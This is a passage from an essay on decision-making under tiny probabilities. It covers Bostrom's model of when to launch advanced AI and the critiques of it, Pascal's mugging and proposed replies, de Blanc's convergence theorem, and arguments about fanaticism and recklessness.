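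But nobody has chosen between 40 years and 1,400, so applying those studies here is a large extrapolation. A person might value each year up to 100 almost equally and care little about living longer. Bostrom considers a view of this kind, on which a life is like a cup that is full at about 70. He thinks it is attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would presumably relieve. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people value their lives, but little evidence of how they would value a thousandth year. A more drastic option is to cap how good any outcome can be, a decision rule discussed later.

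### Why Bostrom does not recommend a 97% risk

The 97% figure applies only if the choice is between launching now and never launching, a year of life has the same value whenever it comes, and only the life expectancy of people now alive matters. Bostrom relaxes the first two assumptions. When a reader took him to mean that a 97% risk is acceptable, he replied that this would be highly misleading, because the model shows only that launching at that risk would raise life expectancy. He also warns in the paper that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

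His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they have a system ready, then pause briefly before releasing it widely. He expects safety research to speed up at that point, because researchers can then study the actual system. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The first 1.3 years therefore remove nearly half the risk, but about 3% of people die in that time.

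In one scenario, the system is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. The best pause is 3.6 months if launching today would carry a 5% risk, 9.4 months if the risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. Pauses of exactly 3.6 months and 1.3 years appear throughout Bostrom's table because he assumes that progress slows at those points. The advice to keep the pause short therefore depends heavily on a guess about how long the fast progress would last.

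Testing can improve on a pause of fixed length. Bostrom adds imperfect safety tests to the model and assumes the developer starts out very unsure of the risk. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. In the five-year scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lower the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. In another scenario, they shorten the pause by about two years and slightly raise the risk.

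He also worries that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. It might come too early and discredit later ones, drive the work into secret or military programmes, or become permanent. He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead for safety work, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts the current lead at only a few months, which limits how much safety a company could gain this way.

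### Consent, children and humanity's future

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority. When a reader raised a similar objection, Bostrom answered that a patient also needs to know the trade-offs before deciding, and that one can analyse them without settling who should decide. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't entitle a developer to act on the result.

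Häggström also doubts that people want what the model maximises. He thinks the average person would reject the whole idea of accepting some risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Several readers added that people want their children to live happy lives and the world to go on. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours a later launch, while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. That may be true among people already alive, but a wish for great-grandchildren also favours a later launch, and no comparable wish favours an earlier one. Bostrom conceded that a desire for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he had set aside.

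Readers disagreed about how strong that desire is. Some pointed to falling birth rates, and to a survey in which people did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Others pointed to nuclear waste rules that cover hundreds of years, and argued that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived happily. None of this evidence gives an exact weight for the future, but a modest weight is enough to change when to launch. One reader modified the model to assume that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example above, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, this would delay the launch from 9.4 years to about 20 and cut the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%.

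Another reader compared two deals. In the first, there is a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. In the second, it is certain that 97% of people die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Both deals give the same expected years of life, and most people would find the second monstrous. Yet the first seems worse to anyone who cares about humanity's future, because it will probably leave nobody alive. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the second deal also makes people's fates very unequal. These are good reasons to condemn the lottery, but they don't make the first deal better.

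Another assumption of the model is that death is the worst possible outcome, but some readers feared permanent servitude to AI systems or to the people who control them. If there is a 5% chance of a fate as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the minimum chance of success needed to justify the risk rises from 2.9% to 7.9% in the simplest model.

Critics also proposed other ways to save people alive today, such as research on ageing and cryonics. Bostrom agreed that progress on these would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime. In the scenario where the system is five years away and the risk today is 50%, a collapse in death rates just as the system became ready would lengthen the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. But he did not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so he left it out of his main results.

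Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying would suit people who care only about those now alive. Bostrom told readers that he does not, all things considered, endorse considering only people now alive, but thinks that doing so could be one part of a more complex moral view. He accepted that people might quote the paper carelessly. His disclaimers are clear, but he sometimes omits them, as when he concludes that surgery is the appropriate analogy.

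### Counting people who do not yet exist

Bostrom's 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste* assessed delay impersonally, counting everyone who might ever live. He argued that, on this view, even a very long delay in technological development can be worthwhile if it makes human extinction less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of that time, which is about as bad as adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction, while a delay of a decade would hardly matter.

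This choice greatly changes the best time to launch in the 2026 model. If only humanity's survival counts, the danger in waiting is that something else destroys humanity before the launch. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year and the AI risk falls by a tenth each year, it is best to launch when the AI risk has fallen to 0.001/(0.001 + 0.105), or about 0.9%. The limit was nearly 19% when only people now alive were counted. Starting from a 50% risk, humanity would wait about 38 years instead of nine. If other dangers were ten times as great, at 1% a year, the limit would rise to about 9%.

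The two works are compatible because they answer different questions. A person who cares about both existing and future people has to weigh the two answers, and neither work explains how. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* describes *Astronomical Waste* as the intellectual foundation for giving extinction extraordinary moral weight, and rejects giving it that weight. Häggström, who cares about future generations, had also been uneasy about Bostrom's earlier work. In a 2016 book, he worried that politicians might take literally Bostrom's estimate that a minute reduction in extinction risk would be enormously valuable.

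### Growth and the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. In his model, as Bostrom summarises it, AI makes the economy grow faster but carries the same risk of extinction every year, and a planner decides how long to keep running it. The best length of time depends strongly on how quickly extra consumption loses value.

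Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, consumption wouldn't grow without it, and each year of running it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that a year of life is now worth six times a person's annual consumption. Running AI for one more year adds 10% to consumption but risks a 1% chance of losing everything, so the planner should keep running it until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption.

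If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the planner stops after 40 years, having accepted a 33% chance of extinction to make people 55 times as rich. If extra consumption loses value faster, so that an additional dollar is worth a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of about 4%. The planner stops sooner in this case because rich people gain little from more money and have a great deal to lose by dying.

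Jones finds that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates. Extra years of life may lose value more slowly than extra consumption, because a person who already has everything she wants to buy may still want more time to enjoy it. This helps explain why Bostrom's analysis, in which the benefit is mostly extra years of life, can justify larger risks than a model that includes only income.

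### Why the bet is not Pascalian

One reader objected that 1,400 years is arbitrary, and that a million or a billion would have favoured an immediate launch in all but extreme cases. This is correct if the choice is between launching now and never launching. If success would bring a million years of life, and each year counts equally, the break-even chance of success falls to 1 in 25,000. As in Pascal's mugging, a large enough number could justify launching at any chance of success above zero.

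The chance of a much longer life does not justify a much higher risk if waiting makes the launch safer. In the example where the risk falls by a tenth each year, replacing 1,400 years with an infinitely long life raises the acceptable risk only from 18.6% to 19.2%. Launching today and launching in ten years offer the same length of life, so that length barely affects the choice between them. The choice depends mainly on how much safety people gain by waiting and how many die in the meantime. An enormous benefit can dominate the decision only when one of the options gives up any chance of it.

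Even the now-or-never bet differs from a Pascal's mugging, because its prize is finite and Bostrom calculates it from a known death rate. Its break-even chances of success, from about 3% to 70%, are also large enough for evidence and argument to bear on them. Someone can refuse the bet at a 97% risk without rejecting expected value. She may think that 35 times as many years would not be 35 times as good, or she may want to count the people who would never be born.

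## Pascal's mugging and the probability of extreme promises

In a Pascal's mugging, someone promises or threatens something enormous, gives almost no reason to believe it, and asks for a small payment. Whatever tiny probability the listener gives the promise, the mugger can name a number so large that paying seems to have the higher expected value. Nearly everyone thinks the listener should refuse, but it is hard to say why. According to one group of answers, the listener has the probability wrong.

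### A wallet for a thousand quadrillion happy days

Bostrom (2009) tells the best-known version as a dialogue in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun meets the mathematician Blaise Pascal in a dark alley and offers to pay him back generously tomorrow if Pascal hands over his wallet today. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the wallet's contents. Pascal refuses again because he doubts that the mugger has that much money. This is a good answer, since a bigger promise is usually less credible.

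The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal thinks the chance that he has these powers, and will use them to keep any promise he makes that night, is one in 10 quadrillion, or 1 in 10¹⁶. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days, so the expected value of accepting is

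10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days,

for the price of one. Pascal hands over his wallet.

Pascal loses his wallet partly because he values a thousand happy days a thousand times as much as one, with no upper limit. His other mistake is to state how likely the mugger is to keep any promise before hearing what the promise is. The mugger can then promise a reward large enough to outweigh the low probability.

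Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue with a Pascal who notices the second mistake. He gives odds that depend on the offer. The chance that the mugger delivers x days of bliss is now 1/(10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so no single promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger asks how likely he is to promise each number of days, and Pascal guesses 1 in 2ⁿ for n days. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that whenever he would offer n days, 2ⁿ others like him will silently offer the same. The extra muggers cancel Pascal's 1 in 2ⁿ, and the expected value becomes the sum, over every n, of

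n/(10⁶ × (n + 1,000)).

For large n, each term is close to one millionth, and infinitely many such terms add up to infinity. Pascal gives the story about the boss a chance of 1 in 10¹⁸, but an infinite sum divided by 10¹⁸ is still infinite.

Pascal could make the sum tiny by choosing odds that fall exponentially with the number of days, but he admits that his only reason would be to keep his wallet. A good reply to the mugger has to give an independent reason why the probability falls so fast.

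### Why a tiny probability is not small enough

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Pascal's Mugging*, gave the problem its name. His mugger asks for five dollars and threatens that, if he doesn't get it, he will use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers:

- 3^3 is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.
- 3^^3 is 3^27 = 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3^(3^(3^…)), with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it.

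A fourth arrow repeats the step from two arrows to three, and the result is too large for any comparison to help.

Yudkowsky worried about an AI that gets its probabilities from a complexity prior, a formal version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. The prior gives a hypothesis a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it, so each extra bit halves the probability. The mugger's story is complicated because it involves a world outside ours and someone there who wants five dollars. If describing it takes a million bits, its probability is about 1 in 10^301,030.

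That probability is still far too large to protect the AI. A tower of only four threes has about 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by the probability of the mugger's story removes only about 300,000 of them. The number 3^^^^3 is incomparably larger than this tower, yet a short program can describe it. Adding another arrow lengthens the program by a few bits, which might make the story a few hundred times less likely, but it increases the number of victims by a vastly larger factor.

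The mugger needs a number that is both enormous and simple to describe, and most large numbers are not simple. A typical number with a trillion digits has no pattern, so its shortest description is roughly as long as the number itself. A complexity prior gives such a number a probability of roughly one divided by the number, or less, so the mugger would gain nothing by choosing a longer one.

The case resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite loss. Critics of the wager reply that there are many possible gods, including one who admits only atheists to heaven. Since every option then has some chance of an infinite reward, critics can easily argue that the infinities cancel. Finite rewards cancel less easily, because if paying the mugger is even slightly more likely to save 3^^^^3 people than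 refusing, that difference outweighs everything else the AI might care about. Bostrom's Pascal tries to escape the argument by expressing doubts about infinity, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

Most people would laugh at the mugger and walk away. Yudkowsky thinks they are right, and says he would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than pay. He worries that an AI built to follow a complexity prior exactly would have no separate common sense to overrule the result. He offered no solution in 2007.

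### De Blanc's theorem

The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that an agent of this kind has trouble even if no mugger ever appears. In his model, the agent sends a number to its environment, receives a number back, and gets some utility from the answer. He makes three assumptions:

1. The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment that fits what it has seen.
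2. These probabilities may shrink as the agent goes down a list of all computer programs, but some computable function that is always positive sets a floor under them.
3. Utility has no upper limit in size, and some computable function that also has no upper limit stays below that size.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of any input the agent has not yet tried is undefined.

The proof defines B(j) as the largest answer that any of the first j programs gives to the new input. No computable function can stay above B forever, because a program that exceeded it would itself be on the list. De Blanc then constructs environments that agree with everything the agent has observed, but respond to the new input with an outcome whose utility is at least B(j) in absolute value. The probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than a computable function allows, so for infinitely many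 of them, utility times probability is at least 1 in absolute value. A sum with infinitely many such terms does not converge.

In a simpler example, the possible outcomes of an action have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on, and utilities 4, −16, 64, −256, 1,024 and so on. Multiplying each probability by its utility gives 2, −4, 8, −16, 32 and so on. An agent that adds these products in order gets running totals of 2, −2, 6, −10 and 22. The totals keep changing sign and growing in magnitude, so the agent never learns whether the action is good or bad.

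*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that act and observe repeatedly. If outcomes can be good without limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If they can also be bad without limit, it is always undefined. The agent cannot use expected utility to choose a policy in either case.

He doubts one of his own assumptions, that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, and compares such an agent to a person who cares about her perceptions of her family and not about her family. Dropping that assumption is one way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The agent could also have a utility function that no program can compute, or could rule out some computable environments. He thinks the simplest remedy may be to put a limit on utility, which is discussed later with the other decision rules. Anyone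 who wants to keep an unlimited utility function therefore has to give up one of the theorem's other assumptions, but the theorem does not prove that every such function is incoherent.

Recent work has not removed this choice. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, from maximising rewards to a much wider range of goals. The extension requires a continuous utility function, meaning roughly that two histories that match for long enough have nearly the same utility. Because the model has finitely many actions and perceptions at each step, every continuous utility function has an upper limit, so the theory does not cover a Pascal who values happy days without limit.

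*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) keeps utility unlimited but changes how expected value is calculated. It uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes, to give exact values to many gambles whose expected value is infinite. One is the St Petersburg game, which pays 2ⁿ units if a coin first lands heads on toss n. Every possible n adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. With hyperreals, a 50% chance of playing the game is worth half as much as playing it, while under the ordinary method both have the same infinite value. This improves comparisons between such gambles, but it gives Pascal no reason to refuse the mugger, because any positive chance of a large enough infinite prize still beats every gamble with finite prizes.

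### The same problem without a mugger

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his AI forecasts, has argued that ordinary actions have the same problem. A donation for mosquito nets will probably protect some children from malaria. It is less likely that one of those children will grow up to cure a form of cancer, and less likely still that the shipment will start a war. There is also a far smaller chance that one of the children will meet travellers from another dimension and save or doom more people than our universe could hold.

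At first, each new possibility changes the expected value less than the one before. But if the stakes eventually grow faster than the probabilities shrink, the later possibilities outweigh all the earlier ones. The expected value of giving the nets then swings between very good and very bad, like the running totals above. Refusing to pay a mugger also has many remote possible consequences, so it raises the same difficulty.

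Ignoring outcomes below some probability would give a definite answer, but that answer would depend mostly on the outcomes just above the cut-off. In the earlier example, keeping outcomes with a chance of at least 1 in 16 gives a total of −10, and lowering the cut-off to 1 in 32 changes the total to +22.

Even if good deeds probably have more good remote effects than bad ones, the total of their possible effects can still fail to converge, because a single later possibility may be larger than all the earlier ones together. A stronger objection is that nobody has shown that a sensible person's beliefs about mosquito nets have this pattern. If her probabilities fall fast enough as the stakes rise, every action has an ordinary expected value. She then needs a reason to think they fall that fast, which the replies to the mugger try to provide.

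### Few people can decide the fate of many

Suppose a stranger asks a woman for $100. He says that he has almost finished designing a safe superintelligence, and that her money would pay for the last computing time he needs. He promises that if she gives it, 10³⁰ people will live happily across the galaxy, and that if she doesn't, none of them will. Suppose also that $100 given to a health charity would save 0.02 lives on average, and that she values a happy future life as much as a life saved now. The stranger's offer then has a higher expected value than the charity if the chance that her money secures this future is above 0.02/10³⁰, or 2 in 10³².

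Robin Hanson suggested a reason to give such offers an extremely low probability. If one person decides the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be in that position. Before considering any evidence, the woman should therefore think it very unlikely that she is in it. This "leverage penalty" divides the probability of the stranger's story by N, which here is 10³⁰. If the story would otherwise deserve a probability of one in a million, it now gets 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³⁰ = 10⁻³⁶. The expected number of lives is 10³⁰ × 10⁻³⁶, or one in a million, far less than the charity's 0.02. Promising more lives doesn't raise the expected number, because N cancels.

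In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky objects that a person who reasons this way could never believe such a claim, however good the evidence. He imagines a poorly dressed man who offers to save a googolplex (10^(10^100)) of lives for five dollars, then snaps his fingers, and a giant silhouette appears in the sky. Someone who gave the man's story a prior probability below one in a googolplex should apparently still be certain that he is a fraud.

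Suppose she thinks the chance of hallucinating such a silhouette if his story were false was one in a trillion. Seeing it can then multiply the odds in his favour by at most a trillion, which makes almost no difference to odds of one in a googolplex. She could spend years helping him rescue people in other dimensions and still conclude that she was hallucinating. That seems wrong, because at some point a sane person would start to believe what she saw.

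This objection is serious if the penalty is a theory of belief, but less serious if the penalty is used only for decisions. The woman with the $100 starts with a probability of 10⁻³⁶ and should pay once it rises above 2 × 10⁻³². She therefore needs evidence about 20,000 times as likely if the stranger is telling the truth as if he is not, and she would need the same if he had promised a googolplex of lives. If several independent experts checked his design and found that it worked, that might be enough. She would then give him the money while remaining almost certain that the promised future will not come. That is strange, but she would not be ignoring the evidence.

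The penalty also fits some muggings badly. Bostrom's mugger promises happy days to Pascal alone, so nobody else's fate depends on Pascal. A defender could count days of life instead of people and argue that only one of Pascal's days can decide all the others. Another difficulty is that a bystander who overhears the stranger has no influence over the 10³⁰ people, so the penalty seems not to apply to her. She would then give the same story a vastly higher probability than the woman the stranger is addressing. To avoid this, the penalty would have to cover the chance of standing next to such an important person, and it is not obvious why that chance should be equally small.

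### Many muggers

Hiller and Hasan's own answer resembles the "many gods" reply to Pascal's wager. In their dialogue, a passer-by points out that someone else in the alley might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused to pay. Pascal has no reason to think this less likely than the mugger's keeping his promise. In their view, the mugger's trick is to draw attention to a remote possibility on one side of the choice and leave out the equally remote ones on the other. Once Pascal includes both, they cancel, and he keeps his wallet simply because it has money in it.

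The mugger protests that he, unlike anyone else in the alley, has given his word. Hiller and Hasan reply that his request is evidence against him, because someone with unlimited powers would have little reason to ask for a wallet. Suppose one in a million beings with such powers would try to get a stranger's wallet this way, compared with one in a thousand people without them. The request would then make it a thousand times less likely that he has the powers. Commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* had the same argument. One said that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another answered that this is no guide to someone who opens with an outrageous claim and stands to profit from it.

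They do not think people should ignore small probabilities in general. Driving a car has a slight chance of making climate change worse and a smaller chance of somehow making it better. Those chances differ for a known reason, so the driver should count them. Similarly, moving away from a mugger lowers the chance that he will knock Pascal out, even though the chance of this happening in any particular quadrillionth of a second is tiny.

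Suppose a stranger asks a woman for $100 to finish a superintelligence that he says will bring about a wonderful future. If she has only his word, she can reply that the good and bad possibilities are symmetrical. Her money might pay for the last step towards that future, but his untested superintelligence might also destroy one that other researchers would have achieved. If she keeps the money, she might give it to somebody who turns out to matter more. Once he publishes a method that other people can test, the possibilities are no longer symmetrical, and she has to judge his project as she would any other.

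However, the two sides have to match extremely closely. With 10³⁰ lives at stake, a difference of more than 2 in 10³² between the chances on each side decides what she should do with $100. Her feeling that two strange stories are about equally likely cannot be that exact, and with 3^^^^3 lives the match would have to be closer still. Yudkowsky raised this difficulty in 2007. Hiller and Hasan answer that Pascal has no reason, from his own position, to expect more from one set of remote possibilities than from the other. But this relies on something like the principle of indifference, whose results depend on how a person divides up the possibilities.

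If the mugger's request is evidence against him, the match is not exact either. Refusing would then be better than paying by an enormous margin, and Pascal should be willing to spend a fortune to avoid strangers who might ask for his wallet. He would keep his wallet, but tiny probabilities would still determine his decisions.

Pairing can also fail when the list of possibilities is endless. Suppose refusing could lead to gains with expected values of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and to losses of the same sizes. If Pascal matches each gain with the loss of the same size, the total is zero. If he instead matches each loss with the next larger gain (2 with 4, 4 with 8, and so on), every pair leaves a net gain and the total is infinite. He can use symmetry to reach an answer only if he has some reason to prefer the first way of matching.

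### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, treated the problem as one of unreliable estimates. GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011) starts with restaurant reviews. Most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews more than an average of 5 stars from three. The website BeerAdvocate adjusted for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, its average rating, to every beer. A beer with one five-star review would score 3.78, and a beer with a hundred five-star reviews would score 4.88.

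The same reasoning applies to estimates of how much good an action does. Suppose a person's prior for the value of such actions is a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Somebody then estimates the value of an action at X, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is s. Bayes' rule combines the two by weighting each mean by one divided by its variance:

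(0 × 1 + X × 1/s²)/(1 + 1/s²) = X/(1 + s²).

If the estimate is precise, she can accept it almost as it stands. With X = 10 and s = 0.1, the adjusted value is 9.9. A mugger's claim is so rough that the true value could easily be zero, so Karnofsky sets the error equal to the claim itself. With s = X, the adjusted value is

X/(1 + X²),

which is slightly less than 1/X. A claim of 10 shrinks to 0.10, and a claim of 100 shrinks to 0.01. Above X = 1, the more the mugger promises, the less his offer is worth. Karnofsky thinks this is how it should be, because a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm a hundred, and far more believable than a threat to harm 3^^^3.

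In the donation example, one unit is the 0.02 lives that $100 usually saves. The stranger's 10³⁰ lives are 5 × 10³¹ units, which shrink to about 2 × 10⁻³² units. The woman should ignore him unless he can make the estimate much more precise. An advantage over the leverage penalty is that good measurements can persuade her that the claim is true.

The result depends on the shape of the prior. Under a normal distribution, the chance that an action is more than ten standard deviations above average is only about 1 in 10²³. A Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails, and gives about a 3% chance to values above 10. The next table applies both priors to a claim whose error is as large as the claim.

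| Claim | Adjusted value with a normal prior | Adjusted value with a Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.95 |

With the Cauchy prior, a larger promise no longer makes the offer worse. If the prior's tails are heavier than that, the offer's adjusted value rises with the size of the promise, and the mugger can win again. A complexity prior has this defect because it gives far too much probability to enormous numbers that are simple to describe, such as 3^^^^3.

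The effects of real actions probably have heavier tails than a normal distribution allows. The people who led the campaign against smallpox did far more good than most people do in their careers, and a prior that made this practically impossible would be a poor one. Karnofsky says his analysis also works for a log-normal prior, in which the logarithm of the value follows a normal distribution, if one applies it to the logarithms.

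Suppose the woman uses a log-normal prior in which one standard deviation is a factor of ten and the typical $100 donation is worth one unit. If she thinks the stranger's estimate is also uncertain by a factor of ten, her adjusted estimate is the square root of his, about 7 × 10¹⁵ units, and she would pay at once. If she thinks his estimate is so unreliable that one unit is only one standard deviation below it, her adjusted estimate is about 1.08 units. With a log-normal prior, her adjusted estimate depends almost entirely on how much error she allows for, and a person who has never tested the stranger's predictions has little basis for choosing that amount.

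Karnofsky admits that he trusts the intuitions behind his argument more than the formal framework, and he doubts that people can usually make the adjustment with an explicit formula. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* similarly criticizes the usual method for treating a well-understood calculation and a poorly understood one as equivalent if they have the same expected value. Karnofsky's argument is persuasive as a warning against rough estimates, but it doesn't prove that every sensible prior protects people from a mugger, because it assumes that the prior has thin tails and that the estimate has a large error.

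### A mugger who uses ordinary facts

All these replies are easiest to accept when the mugger talks about magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) imagines a mugger who doesn't appeal to magic. In a pub, the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about humanity's long future and on realistic, though tiny, probabilities that an everyday action will affect it.

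Karnofsky's adjustment still works well against this mugger, since nobody can accurately estimate how one pint affects the distant future. Hiller and Hasan's reply works only if buying the pint is as likely to harm that future as to help it. They acknowledge this limit, and think that at least some of the risks Balfour discusses are symmetrical in this way. That is easy to believe about a pint of beer, but harder to believe about an action when somebody has designed it to make a good future more likely and can explain how it would work.

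## Decision rules for tiny probabilities

We can reject a mugger's claim, but a tiny probability can also come from a sound argument. A researcher might explain how her project could bring about a wonderful future, and honestly estimate the chance at one in a billion. A donor who accepts that estimate still has to decide whether to fund the project. If she maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on how valuable a future can be, she should fund it if the possible outcome is good enough, however small the chance.

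Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, calls this view fanaticism. He defines it as the claim that, for any finite good and any probability above zero, that probability of some larger finite good is better than the certainty of the smaller one. In his main example, a donor can either spend $2,000 to prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, positronium computers might support blissful minds for ever. Expected value favours the research even if her donation has only a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making it succeed, although she would almost certainly let someone die for nothing. Wilkinson shares the intuition that funding the research is wrong, but he argues that the ways of avoiding fanaticism are worse.

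### Fifty thousand trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how a person can arrive at such a bet by steps that each look sensible. In the paper's story, God gives a dying woman a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years. She accepts, and he keeps offering trades that multiply the years by 10 and the chance by 0.999. After n trades, she has a 0.999ⁿ chance of living 10ⁿ more years.

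| Trades | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 693 | 10^693 | 50% |
| 3,505 | 10^3,505 | 3% |
| 13,809 | 10^13,809 | 1 in a million |
| 46,029 | 10^46,029 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | about 2 in 10²² |

She almost certainly dies that night. Each trade multiplied her expected years by 9.99, so maximizing expected value meant accepting every trade, yet few people would think the last ticket better than the first.

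Beckstead and Thomas consider three responses and find all of them unappealing. One is recklessness, which means accepting that the last ticket is better. Their definition of recklessness is nearly the same as Wilkinson's definition of fanaticism. Another is timidity, which means refusing at least one of the trades because, at that point, no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slight loss of probability.

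The remaining option is to give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The woman could then approve of every trade and still prefer the first ticket to the last. But the devil could charge her a small fee to swap the last ticket for the first, then offer the same trades again. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take doing so more seriously.

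### The St Petersburg game and infinite prizes

Recklessness causes trouble even when every prize is finite. The St Petersburg game described earlier has an infinite expected value, so someone who maximises expected value would trade any prize she won in it for another game. If she had just won 1,024 units, she would hand them back and play again, even though she would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning more. She therefore ranks the game above every one of its possible results, which seems absurd because she is sure to get one of them.

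Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless view has this problem, including views that reject expected value. Given any prize, a reckless person must prefer a 1/2 chance of some larger prize to the first prize for certain. She must also prefer a 1/4 chance of a still larger prize to the second prize for certain, and so on. A single game that offers all these chances is at least as good as any one of them alone, so it is better than every prize in it.

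Infinite prizes make the problem worse. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite prize is better than a guaranteed utopia, the same chance of an infinite prize is better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants are nearly sure that infinite value is impossible. They can use their resources to build an extremely good finite utopia or to search for infinite value. If they were reckless, they would probably keep spending resources on the search even as they became more certain that it would fail.

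In practice, the two aims may coincide for now, since a flourishing civilisation is probably in the best position to find infinite value if there is any. But the reasons for ordinary choices would become strange. For example, the main reason to avoid smoking might be, far more than the risk of lung cancer, the chance of living until somebody discovers how to give people infinite value.

### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

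Wilkinson gives little weight to the intuition against fanaticism, because people handle small probabilities badly. He cites a study in which jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

Kowalczyk's *Saving Fanaticism* gives a more charitable explanation. Suppose a reliable expert says that a small donation has a 1 in 80 quadrillion chance of saving 100 quadrillion lives. The expected number of lives saved is 1.25, which is more than the one life the donor could save for certain. But even an excellent expert has a margin of error. If the true chance could be from 1 to 9 in 400 quadrillion, the expected number could be from 0.25 to 2.25. The donor can therefore accept fanaticism and still reasonably doubt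 that this donation is better than saving one life.

Wilkinson's simplest argument for fanaticism, which he takes from Beckstead, relies on transitivity and a premise he calls Minimal Trade-Offs. This premise is that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for some slight proportional cut in its probability, such as one part in a million. Together, the two premises produce a chain of trades like the devil's, which leads to fanaticism. Wilkinson admits that a critic could reject Minimal Trade-Offs, which may seem less counterintuitive than accepting fanaticism.

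His next argument makes doing so harder to defend. Suppose a critic thinks that a one in a million chance of saving any number of lives is never better than saving one life for certain, and that multiplying every prize in a comparison by the same number never changes which option is better. Then she must think that a one in a million chance of saving any number of lives is no better than curing one headache for certain. And if she lowers the probability from certainty to one in a million in tiny steps, at some step the slight difference in probability must outweigh any difference between the prizes. To avoid this, she has to accept that scale matters, so she might take a gamble when the prizes are small but refuse it when they are all a thousand times as large.

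### Distant galaxies and the Indus valley

Beckstead and Thomas also argue, as does Wilkinson, that people who reject fanaticism must make their choices here depend on distant events. In the following example, a large project and a small one could each create happy lives nearby, and a distant galaxy may contain lives that neither project affects. The columns show three possible states of the world and their probabilities.

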